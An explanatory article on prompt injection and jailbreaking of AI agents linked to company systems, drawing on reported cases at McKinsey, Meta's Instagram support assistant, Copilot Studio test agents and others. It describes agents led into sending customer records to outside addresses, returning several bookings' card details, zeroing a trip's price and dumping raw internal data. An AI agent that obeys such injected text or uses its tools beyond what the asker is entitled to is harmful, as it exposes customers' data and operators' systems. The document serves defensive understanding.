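# Prompt injection and jailbreaking of AI agents that have access to company systems

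## What does it mean to manipulate an AI agent connected to company systems?

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are two ways of making a language model act against the instructions of the people who built or deployed it. A language model is an AI program that takes in text and produces text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker supplies words that the model treats as an instruction, sometimes inside an image or a document, and needs no stolen password or conventional software bug. If the model can only write replies, the result is usually an embarrassing or harmful reply. Companies now connect the same models to customer records, mailboxes and payment systems, where a successful attack can disclose or alter data.

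A model connected in this way is an *agent*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the word has no settled definition. It defines an agent as "a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks" on a user's behalf. Here, an agent is a language model that can call tools, and so can read data and take actions as well as write text. A *tool* is a function the agent may call, such as one that sends an email. A *connector* is a lasting link that lets the agent read or write in another system, such as a mailbox or a code repository. Many connectors follow a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The company that deploys the agent is its *operator*. The operator's written instructions, which come before the conversation, are the *system prompt*.

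### How an agent works

A hypothetical parcel company runs a support agent in the chat window on its website. The agent has one tool to look up an order by its number, one to change an order's delivery address, and one to issue a refund. Its instructions in the system prompt are to help customers with their own parcels and to refund only parcels that the company has lost. Real operators build similar agents, and OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes fetching a user's account details and refunding a lost order among its examples of tools.

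Suppose a customer asks where order 4417 is. The company's software joins the system prompt, descriptions of the three tools and the customer's message into one text and sends it to the model. The model then produces more text, which may be a reply for the customer or a *tool call*, which gives the name of a tool and the values to fill in. Here, those would be the look-up tool and the number 4417.

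A tool call is only a request to the company's ordinary software. Anthropic tells developers in *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own". The software picks out the call, queries the order database, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which then writes its reply or proposes another call. These steps may repeat several times for one customer's question.

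In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the loop into six steps. Their version includes an optional search of a document store and an optional stage of reasoning before the call. They also point out that a conventional program keeps different kinds of input in separate channels, while an agent combines its operator's instructions, the user's message and every tool result in a single text. Markers separate the parts, but the model processes the whole text as one sequence, including any parts written by strangers.

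The risk also depends on credentials. The parcel company's database cannot identify the customer who is typing. It receives requests from the company's own software, which logs in with the company's account, and in the simplest design that account can open every order on file. If the software carries out any well-formed call, only a sentence in the system prompt keeps a customer from seeing other people's parcels. Anthropic's description of the model as only requesting actions is accurate, but this offers little protection if the software carries out every request.

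### Wrong sentences and unauthorised actions

Suppose the parcel agent tells a customer that the company pays double for lost parcels. The claim is false and may lose the company some goodwill or lead to an argument, but no money is paid out until somebody acts on it.

In an early real-life case, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot in September 2022 that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. Within days, strangers got it to post nonsense, reveal its own instructions and threaten to overthrow the president (Willison, 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*). The bot could only post text, so the harm to the start-up was limited to ridicule and the exposure of its prompt.

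If a stranger gets the parcel agent to use the address tool to change someone else's order, the parcel goes to the wrong address. This can happen without anyone believing what the agent wrote or any employee approving the change.

The look-up tool is a less obvious case, because the stranger receives only a sentence from it. But if that sentence contains another customer's home address, the agent has already taken an action by reading a record the stranger had no right to see. Moving data to someone who is not entitled to it is called *exfiltration*, and an agent can do it through an ordinary chat reply as well as through an email tool.

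How much harm an attack does therefore depends heavily on what the agent can access. The Frontier Model Forum compares the effect of the same injected instruction on two agents. In a tightly confined agent with narrow permissions it has limited effect, while in one with broad access to files and stored passwords it could lead to data theft or unauthorised changes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, offers a rule of thumb that equates the impact of an attack with the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. For the parcel company, that means reading any order, redirecting any parcel and refunding anything the refund tool accepts. This is an upper bound, and a particular attack may do much less harm. An operator can work it out in advance from the list of tools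 and permissions, without predicting what an attacker will write.

### The confused deputy

This sort of failure predates language models. In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 essay about an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

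Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned that file's name told the compiler to put the debugging output there. Because the compiler had permission to write to the file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

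That user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it wrote to the file at the user's request. Hardy explains that the compiler ran with authority from both the user who started it and the company that installed it, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a given file. The code for debugging output was correct when the engineers wrote it, but became wrong when they gave the compiler the extra permission. Patching the rules case by case made them unwieldy. By Hardy's last count, the conditions for letting a program open a file contained fourteen logical operators.

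The parcel agent fits this pattern closely. Its tools may be faultless, and safe when used by staff who are entitled to open any order. They become dangerous when the company lets a program call them at the request of strangers while using the company's own account. The database then has the same flaw as Tymshare's operating system, because it checks whether the agent may change the address but does not check who requested the change.

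The comparison does not extend to the remedy. Hardy's compiler could not mark which authority it was using, but Hardy describes how engineers could rebuild the system so that it did. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. On that view, an operator can reduce the risk and limit the damage but cannot fix the model itself.

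### Who is the attacker?

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, such as someone who opens the parcel company's chat window and tries to talk the agent out of its rules. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent, and someone else plants instructions in data the agent will read. For example, if the parcel company's order records include a delivery note written by the sender, a dishonest sender could put instructions in it. When the recipient asks days later where the parcel is, the look-up tool returns the record, and the planted text enters the model's input with it. The recipient may never learn that this happened. In David C's example from recruitment, an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and a screening system acts on it when a recruiter asks for a score.

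*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind technical report, treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as fundamentally different problems, even though some attack and defence techniques work for both. Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection, warns against buying a filter trained on jailbreaks to stop injections. In his series of posts *Prompt injection*, he points out that such a filter may catch a request for a napalm recipe but let through an instruction to forward the latest sales figures. Forwarding figures is a normal office task that becomes an attack because of who asked for it, which the wording may not reveal.

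Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap when any stranger can be the user. Wang and colleagues note that researchers generally class the user's message as trusted input, alongside the system prompt, and tool results as untrusted. That is reasonable for an assistant that works in its user's own mailbox, but it makes little sense for the parcel company, whose chat window is open to everyone and whose records belong to thousands of other people. The chat window is an *exposed interface*, meaning any point through which someone outside the company can send text or requests that reach the agent. If a stranger uses it to get an undeserved refund, the message is a jailbreak because it breaks the operator's rules, and also a prompt injection because it is untrusted text that overrides a trusted prompt.

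Willison accepts that the overlap is large, since many chat applications implement their safety rules in the system prompt, but would keep "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety training inside the model itself. That usage is too narrow for public-facing agents, where the rule at stake is often the operator's and concerns refunds or records. From here on the words have these meanings:

- A *jailbreak* is input by which the person using a model gets it to break rules that its developer or operator has set.
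- *Direct prompt injection* consists of instructions that an attacker types to the agent itself. At a public-facing agent it overlaps with jailbreaking.
- *Indirect prompt injection* consists of instructions that a third party plants in material the agent reads while working for someone else.

### Where the terms come from

On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation made GPT-3 do something other than translate it. The next day, Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in which a website puts a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of that input as a command. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company had already reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on May 3 of that year.

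The name "prompt injection" has caused some of the confusion. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) observed that people who do not know SQL injection guess that the term means any bad prompt somebody puts into a chatbot.

In all the early examples, the attacker typed to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks in which "it is not the user prompting". It showed that an attacker could remotely influence a stranger's session by planting text where an application was likely to retrieve it. The researchers' targets included Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications built on GPT-4. In one demonstration, text hidden from human visitors to a web page affected the Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar. They also foresaw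 that email assistants could read hostile messages and pass them on, like a computer worm. Research has since shifted toward indirect injection, which is the subject of 20 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025.

### How researchers count success

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two ways of counting can give very different numbers. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and attempts are independent, an attacker with a hundred tries has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A tester could accurately report that agent's attack success rate as 1 per cent per attempt or 63 per cent per scenario. Kurakin and colleagues count by scenario, and their automated attacker can try many candidate texts before a scenario counts as a failure.

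An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker adjusts to a particular defence, usually over repeated attempts. A *static benchmark*, by contrast, is a fixed set of attacks written in advance. Kurakin and colleagues report that static attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, but that adaptive attacks still worked in late 2026.

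## How do outsiders reach an agent that works with internal data?

Outsiders can reach such an agent in four ways, and the parcel company could be open to all of them. A stranger can type into the company's public chat window, or send the company something, such as a complaint form, that an agent used by its staff will read later. A stranger may also be able to get in through a security flaw in the software around the agent, such as an administration page with no password. Finally, a stranger can take over an employee's account and use the agent that the employee has already connected to the company's systems.

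| Route | What the outsider does | Must the outsider manipulate the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation | Types to an agent that the company offers the public | Usually |
| Planted material | Sends a ticket, document or email that an internal agent later reads | Yes |
| Open endpoint or panel | Connects to the software around the agent | No |
| Taken-over account | Logs in as an employee whose agent has connectors | No |

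An attacker who uses a public conversation or a planted document supplies text, and the attack fails unless the model acts on it. As Park explains in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, a planted support ticket contains nothing that a firewall would recognise as hostile. Without an agent to read it, the ticket would just sit in a database.

An attacker who uses an open endpoint or a taken-over account may never write a prompt, or may write an ordinary one that the agent would be right to carry out for the person who appears to be asking. Training the model to resist manipulation does not help in either case.

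### Open endpoints and panels

Besides the model, an agent's operator runs a web server, a database of past conversations, often a store of documents, and a page where administrators change settings. These parts communicate through *endpoints*, which are addresses where software accepts requests from other software. Each endpoint needs its own *authentication*, a check on who is sending the request.

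Staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use an internal AI platform called Lilli to chat, analyse documents and search more than 100,000 internal files. In February 2026 CodeWall, a company that sells automated security testing, set its own AI agent to attack the platform with no login and no inside knowledge. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the documentation for more than 200 endpoints was public, 22 of those endpoints required no authentication, and one of the 22 was vulnerable to SQL injection. CodeWall reports that within two hours its agent could read and write to the whole production database.

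CodeWall reports that 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts were accessible. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, which are the operator's instructions to the model. CodeWall points out that an attacker could have rewritten them without anyone noticing, and so changed the advice Lilli gave McKinsey's consultants. The attacker would not have needed to trick the model into ignoring its operator's instructions.

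CodeWall notified McKinsey on March 1. CodeWall says that McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day and took the documentation out of public view. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says it was fixed "within hours". It adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

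The dispute is about how much data CodeWall could reach. According to BeyondMachines, analysts have objected that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, so its figures may be counts of database rows rather than of records it retrieved. McKinsey also said that the underlying files were stored separately and were never at risk, according to ig.technology. CodeWall told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the blog post before the two sides agreed on a publication date.

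CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts are largely compatible. CodeWall describes what its agent could have read, and says it looked at no more than it needed to confirm the flaws. McKinsey's statement is about what anyone actually read, and covers only client information, not employees' accounts or the system prompts. Both accept that the vulnerability existed, but the evidence for its scale comes only from CodeWall, which was advertising a product.

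The publicity soon prompted a similar check by Security Research Labs (SRLabs), a security consultancy. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx, describes a publicly accessible AI assistant at a large, unnamed organisation. Its developers had left a debug setting on, so anyone on the internet could see a debug page, which shows programmers the internal state of a program when it fails. The page displayed the system prompt and an administrator's username and password. The administration panel required no second proof of identity, so the researchers could log in with these details. They could then read every conversation, open files users had uploaded and change the agent's configuration.

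The panel also displayed live identity tokens. A *token* is a digital pass that a login system issues so that software can act for a user without asking for the password again. One of them let its holder look up anyone in the organisation's staff directory, which held millions of accounts for current and former employees. The researchers made a single test query, which returned a complete profile.

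Rehme and colleagues never manipulated the model, and they write that "the poor agent was certainly not at fault". Ordinary precautions would have stopped them or limited what they reached, such as turning off the debug setting, restricting access to the panel, keeping the tokens out of sight, or issuing tokens that opened only the user's own profile. Rehme and colleagues blame haste and the nature of these products. An AI assistant often has legitimate access to documents, calendars and identities, so a leak from its server exposes more than a leak from a typical website would.

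A flaw in a supplier's software can also leave an operator's panel open to outsiders. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw, disclosed by IBM on October 28, 2026, in Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents. Langflow had an automatic login, on by default, that gave a full administrator session to anyone who requested one. Earlier fixes had shortened these sessions but still let strangers obtain them.

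### Permission to edit a single agent

Companies use Dialogflow CX, a Google cloud service, to build chatbots for customer support, banking and health care. Developers could add their own code to these chatbots. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes a flaw that let anyone with permission to edit one chatbot take over every chatbot in the same project that used this feature. Google ran the added code for all of a project's chatbots in one shared environment and did not stop the code from altering that environment. An attacker could read customers' conversations and insert replies that appeared to come from the chatbot, such as a request to log in again.

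This flaw was open to fewer attackers than the one at McKinsey, because an attacker already needed that permission, which The Hacker News (2026) calls "the whole entry point". An outsider would first have had to take over an account that had it. Varonis, a data-security company, tested the flaw only in its own Google Cloud environment.

Varonis reported the problem in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. Varonis says it knows of no real attack, and a Google spokesperson told Axios that the company had "no known indication of customer compromise" (Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*). These statements are less reassuring than usual because, by Varonis' account, the customer's logs did not record changes to the shared environment. The attacker's preparatory edits did leave traces that customers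 can still look for.

### An employee's account and its connectors

In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron got from a public discussion forum to OpenAI's internal code in less than 72 hours (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026, *Hacking OpenAI*). The forum, where OpenAI's users help one another, ran on Discourse, a widely used forum program. Discourse relied on an outdated component for processing images. The component's developers had fixed a weakness in it about a year before, but the fix had not reached the version on the forum. The researchers used the weakness to take control of the forum's server.

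People could sign in to the help forum with their OpenAI accounts, and OpenAI had misconfigured its *single sign-on*, the system that lets one login serve several services. Control of the forum therefore gave the researchers a way into the ChatGPT accounts of people who logged in there, including OpenAI employees. According to Deutscher (2026), *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*, the same sign-on system also manages employees' access to sensitive internal systems.

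An OpenAI employee's account included Codex, the company's coding agent, which the employee had connected to OpenAI's private code on GitHub, a code-hosting service. To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers had Codex propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main internal repository, then stopped. OpenAI fixed the problem on its side about 14 hours after their report and later paid them a reward.

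Codex worked as designed. It received a routine request from a logged-in employee's account and used a connector that the employee had approved. A filter for hostile instructions would have found none. Hardy's confused deputy was a program that used its own authority on behalf of a user who lacked it. Here, the sign-on system had already given the researchers the employee's authority, and Codex only made that authority convenient to use.

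Connectors also make a stolen account more valuable. A stolen ChatGPT account exposes the owner's past conversations, and connectors add access to whatever else the owner has linked. rootxharsh and colleagues name Slack and email as further possibilities but did not test them, so how far an attacker could have gone is unknown.

### Access follows the credentials

In each of these cases, whoever reached the interface gained access to whatever the credentials behind it could open. David C's rule of thumb, that an attack has the same impact as direct access to the agent's tools, therefore also holds for intruders who never try to manipulate the model. But a list of the agent's tools is not enough to estimate that impact. The tokens in the SRLabs case opened a staff directory, whether or not the assistant had a tool for searching it. Lilli's database held conversations and system prompts, and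 a Dialogflow agent shared an environment with other agents. At OpenAI, the access came from a connector on an individual employee's account.

In the worst case, an attacker could therefore misuse the three tools of the parcel company's agent and also reach all stored chats, any passwords, tokens or other agents on the same server, and the mailboxes and files that staff have linked to their own assistants.

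An intruder may also be able to do more than a customer who persuades the model. For example, the company's software might refuse to change an address unless the customer has logged in. That check stops a stranger in the chat window even if the model has agreed to the change, but it doesn't stop an intruder who has the administrator's password or can write directly to the order database.

### Counting what is reachable

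Because published break-ins cannot show how common such openings are, several groups have tried to find out by scanning the internet, mostly for *MCP servers*. These programs offer tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. If a company puts one online without a login, an outsider can call its tools directly, without having to trick a model first. The protocol supports logins but does not require them.

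Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 reachable MCP services at 8,758 internet addresses on April 28, 2026. By May 6 the total had passed 21,000. Censys, which maps devices and services on the internet, had begun looking for them only on April 24, so part of the increase probably came from its scanner finding servers that were already online. Of the 12,520 services, 1,056 advertised direct access to a database. Another 145 offered email or other messaging functions, 43 managed customer contacts or sales records, and nine appeared to process payments.

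These categories come from the names of the tools. Censys asked each server to list its tools but never called one. It could therefore establish that a server would list its tools to a stranger, but not whether the tools worked, required a further password, or gave access to anything valuable. One server was labeled as a company's production system and displayed what looked like secret keys, but Censys concluded that it was most likely a decoy or an invented test system.

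Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, confirmed 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which 40.55 per cent offered tools with no authentication. They examined a random selection of these open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one belonged to a company's customer-management system, which its owner had meant for internal use only. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

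That finding is better evidence of harm than any of the large totals, although the study does not give the size of the selection, so it provides no rate. The finding suggests that most open servers hold little of value and that a few expose real people's data. Servers that require a login can also have security flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for giving one program access to an account held elsewhere, and found at least one flaw in every server's login process.

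In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers over four scans in July 2026 and tested 414 of them, of which 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth. Servers without OAuth may still have required a key or some other credential. Padilla gives the number of servers that let strangers use tools without any credential for only one scan, where it was 106 of 464, or about 23 per cent. This is well below the share that Zhou and colleagues found, but the two studies located their servers in different ways.

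Three days later, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared, which fits Padilla's account of developers putting up temporary experiments. But only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated as critical risks disappeared in the same period.

Agents' control panels are even harder to count. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can act through its user's email, calendar and other services. Its documentation advises against putting its control page directly on the internet, but Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed copies on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. Most still required a token before a visitor could see or do anything. On February 9, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company SecurityScorecard had counted 28,663 addresses with exposed panels. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 copies as vulnerable to an attack that would let an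 outsider run commands on the machine.

CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) then reported a count of 63,070 for March 31 and a sharp fall in exposure since February. The scanners used different methods, so the apparent steep rise across the three counts is not a trend. The counts also do not show how many of the panels belonged to companies or were linked to a work mailbox.

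Repeated measurements from one scanner are more informative about growth. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found a 63 per cent increase over nine months in AI-related infrastructure exposed on the internet. That infrastructure includes much more than agents with access to company data.

Attackers can run the same kind of scan. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examined 14 days of logs from one small web host with a few little-visited sites and found that outsiders had searched it for MCP servers and AI assistant credentials. Since outsiders searched even this obscure host, a company that accidentally exposes an MCP server to the internet cannot rely on its address being unknown.

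## How have public-facing agents been talked into revealing or changing records?

Between April 17 and May 31, 2026, outsiders took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts by asking the AI support assistant of Meta, Instagram's owner, to make changes to other people's accounts. They did not use stolen passwords or break into a server. Meta had to notify state authorities in the United States, so this case, unlike most agent incidents, has an official report of its cause and scale.

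### What Meta's assistant could do

Recovering a locked Instagram account had long been slow. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) describes weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Meta saw AI as the solution, and its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported a relative increase of more than 30 per cent that year in the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada, which it attributed partly to AI.

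In March 2026 Meta launched its support assistant across both apps. The assistant was meant to answer questions and act on a growing set of requests, including resetting passwords and changing profile and privacy settings. Meta (2026) said the assistant typically responded in under five seconds. The company had also begun offering it to people who could not log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

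Helping someone who is locked out of an account is much riskier than helping a logged-in user, who has already given a password. The locked-out person has not yet proved their identity and may be the account's owner or a thief.

### The missing check

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated June 5, explains what went wrong. A locked-out user could ask the recovery tool to email a password reset link. Such a link normally goes to the address already on file, because access to that mailbox is some evidence of owning the account. But this tool let the user supply an address and did not properly check that it matched the one on the account. As a result, it sent links to new addresses when it should have rejected the requests.

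Press accounts mention a one-time code instead of a link, but the flaw is the same. The code proved only that the person in the chat controlled the mailbox they had just named, not that they owned the Instagram account. The parcel company would make the same mistake if it confirmed a new delivery address by texting a code to a phone number the stranger had just typed in.

Meta's other protections had mixed results. According to Quartz (2026), Meta's support system treated a person's location as a sign of authorisation, so attackers made their connection appear to come from the victim's region. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, did work. Meta's letter and the hackers who published a video of the method both say that an intruder could log in only if the owner had not turned it on, although Quartz also describes the flaw as a way around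 two-factor authentication. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) reports that some attackers apparently passed extra security checks with fake videos of their targets, made from the targets' Instagram pictures.

### How the abuse spread

Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives April 17 as the start date and May 31, 44 days later, as the date of discovery. Some people may have known about the flaw earlier. Quartz, citing the news site 404 Media, reports that Telegram users were discussing it in March, the month of the launch.

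By the last weekend of May, instructions were circulating on several Telegram channels. Pro-Iranian images appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House, unused since 2017, and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The cosmetics retailer Sephora and Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, also lost control of their accounts. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama account but disputed that the attackers had used the method in the Telegram instructions, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

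Other attackers wanted money. Short Instagram names, such as common first names, can sell for thousands of dollars. Stealing one used to take skill or bribery, such as paying a phone company employee to move the victim's number to another SIM card. Attackers could now do it by chatting with the assistant, and sellers were soon advertising names on the same Telegram channels. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that victims said they could not reach a human for help.

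A Meta spokesperson said on Monday, June 1, that the company had fixed the problem. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. These reports don't prove the fix failed, since some owners may not have noticed an earlier theft until Tuesday, and people selling stolen names have a reason to exaggerate.

### What Meta changed, and how many accounts it counted

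According to its letter, Meta disabled the tool on the day it found the abuse and cancelled every reset link sent through the faulty route. It also required a security check on the affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. Meta promised that, before relaunching the tool, it would make the software check any email address against the account's existing details. It said it was also reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

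The total of 20,225 comes from the Maine filing. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted users whose password had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an intruder had probably entered. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its figure of 37 for that state an upper bound, because some of the people who logged in may have been the rightful owners. Intruders and owners are hard to tell apart afterwards, because an owner who had lost access to an old mailbox would also supply a new address, reset the password and log in.

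this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* wrote that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people, which treats a probable maximum as a minimum. The figure could still be too low for a different reason. If the Telegram discussions in March led to thefts, those thefts happened before the period that Meta reported.

### Was the assistant tricked?

Most reporters wrote that hackers had tricked the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff, and as open to persuasion. In its letter, Meta instead blamed a bug in "a separate code path" and said that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended".

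The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If persuasion was the cause, Meta would need a model that is harder to persuade or a filter on incoming messages, and a new wording might get past either. Security writer Bruce Schneier takes this view in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026). He argues that Meta has probably blocked one tactic among many, that such tactics "cannot be blocked as a class", and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. If a missing comparison was the cause, ordinary code can make the comparison and will return the same answer however the request is worded.

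The evidence favours Meta's account of the cause. The published requests contained a false claim of ownership but no attempt to override the assistant's instructions. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection, and that the mistake was letting a support bot complete an account takeover in one go. A real owner who had lost access to their mailbox could have written the same requests, so they contained nothing that a more suspicious model could have used to detect the fraud.

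Meta's phrase "functioned as intended" is harder to accept for the whole system. Malwarebytes calls the assistant a confused deputy, which fits because the assistant could start password resets on other people's accounts and the system used that power for whoever was typing. Meta chose to connect the assistant to password resets before the check worked. Meta also had a reason to prefer its own explanation, since it could fix a bug and relaunch the product but might have to withdraw an agent that strangers can manipulate. Outsiders cannot inspect the code to verify that explanation.

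The fix only partly answers Schneier's objection. If links go only to addresses already on file, no wording can redirect them. But owners who have lost their old mailbox can't receive those links, and the assistant was reportedly meant to help people link a new one, among other things. Those owners need another way to prove who they are. If a language model has to judge their story, the assistant is again open to persuasion, and the reported fake videos suggest that attackers would try to fool a visual check too.

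### Two test agents on Microsoft's platform

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building agents without programming. Two security companies have shown how outsiders could get customer records from agents built on it. Both companies used test systems and exposed no real customer data.

*A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, attacked a simplified replica of a customer-service agent built by McKinsey. Microsoft had presented the original on YouTube as a model example. (It is a different system from Lilli, McKinsey's internal platform.) The agent read customers' emails, looked up missing details and forwarded each request to the right member of staff, all without needing human approval.

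The agent acted on any email sent to its inbox. The researchers first emailed it to learn the names of its knowledge files and tools. Further emails got it to send an outside address an entire file listing which employees looked after which customers. The file in the replica had only about ten rows, though Sharbat estimates that the agent could send about a hundred at a time. The researchers then obtained customer accounts from Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, in a message containing dozens of records, as many as fitted into one email. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, confirms that Zenity used a Salesforce test environment.

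The agent needed customer data to forward requests to colleagues, but its email tool could send to any address. A tool that could send only to the company's own addresses would have kept both messages inside the company, no matter what instructions the model followed. Sharbat instead recommends that operators specify which addresses may trigger an agent. That works for an internal inbox but less well for customer service, where much of the mail comes from people the company has never heard from.

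Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on April 24 and paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier that screens incoming text for injections. The original emails stopped working. Sharbat expects others to get through, because the same instruction can be phrased in too many ways for a classifier to catch them all. A classifier also leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, so an attacker whose message gets through can reach the same records. Mitchell repeats Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were still open to similar attacks, but does not say how they were counted.

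*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes an AI travel agent that the company built as a test. The agent took bookings, sent summaries and let customers edit their reservations. Its records, including names and card details, were invented. Tenable gave the agent restrictive written instructions and chose a tool that fetched one reservation at a time, expecting the tool to limit each customer to a single record.

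That expectation was wrong, because the agent could use the tool several times in a row. Without any special wording, the researchers asked for a range of reservation numbers, and the agent returned the card details for each in a single message. Even a strict limit of one record would have left the main weakness in place. The tool fetched the reservation for any number it received without checking whose it was, so a single wrong number could expose a stranger's card.

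Tenable's researchers manipulated a travel-booking agent into cutting the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The agent needed its editing tool to change customers' dates or number of guests, but the tool could write to every field in the reservation, including the price.

Tenable reports no fix from Microsoft for any of this. It advises companies that build agents to move sensitive data out of stores the agent can open and to restrict which fields it can edit. Tenable designed the agent it attacked and sells products that look for such weaknesses, so the test cannot show how common they are. But it does show how one could plausibly arise, particularly on a platform where any employee can build an agent without having heard of field-level permissions.

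### An assistant that refused questions about itself

Quarkslab, also a security company, had more difficulty. A client had hired it to run a *red-team exercise*, in which testers act as attackers, against a customer-support assistant in the client's pre-production environment. El Yadini (2026) reports in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* that the first 129 attempts failed. Each had asked the assistant, in some form, to say something about itself. The team made more than two hundred attempts in all and never obtained the system prompt.

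The team then stopped asking about the assistant and instead demanded particular formats for its answers. On the second such attempt, the 131st overall, the assistant returned raw internal data instead of a normal reply. Over the following attempts, the team obtained the names of the specialised agents that handled different topics, the tool calls with their values, the safety classifier's results, and internal procedures written for support staff. A small script then collected the knowledge base one subject at a time.

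According to El Yadini, the rule in the system prompt applied to questions, and nothing checked the answers. To protect the client, Quarkslab published the details using a mock-up of a fictional health insurer. The mock-up's server passes on whatever the model produces. Quarkslab did not know which model its client used and chose a small OpenAI model for the mock-up. The mock-up therefore shows how the attack works, but not how often it succeeded on the real system.

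In the real exercise, a tester who stopped after a hundred attempts would have reported an attack success rate of zero, so tests with too few attempts can miss a vulnerability.

El Yadini considers output filtering the only reliable fix. This is persuasive for raw tool data, most of which ordinary software can recognise and remove. It is less convincing for the internal procedures, because a model can restate them in sentences that look like any other answer. If customers must not read a document, it is safer to keep it out of the store that a customer-facing assistant searches.

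El Yadini does not list customers' records among the material that leaked from the client's system. The leaked material would mainly help an attacker prepare a further attack. In Zenity's test, the researchers needed the names of the files and tools to ask for the data itself.

### When the identity check is weak

Some companies make their agents check who is asking, and attackers then try to get past that check. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) summarises research that Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, presented at the hacker conference DEF CON. The findings earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends.

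Several cases involve email support. The sender's name on an email is easy to fake, and some agents accepted it as proof of identity. Mail systems can verify where a message came from, but this did not always help, because an agent might look up the customer under a different address from the one verified. The agent could then open the victim's account and send the reply to the attacker.

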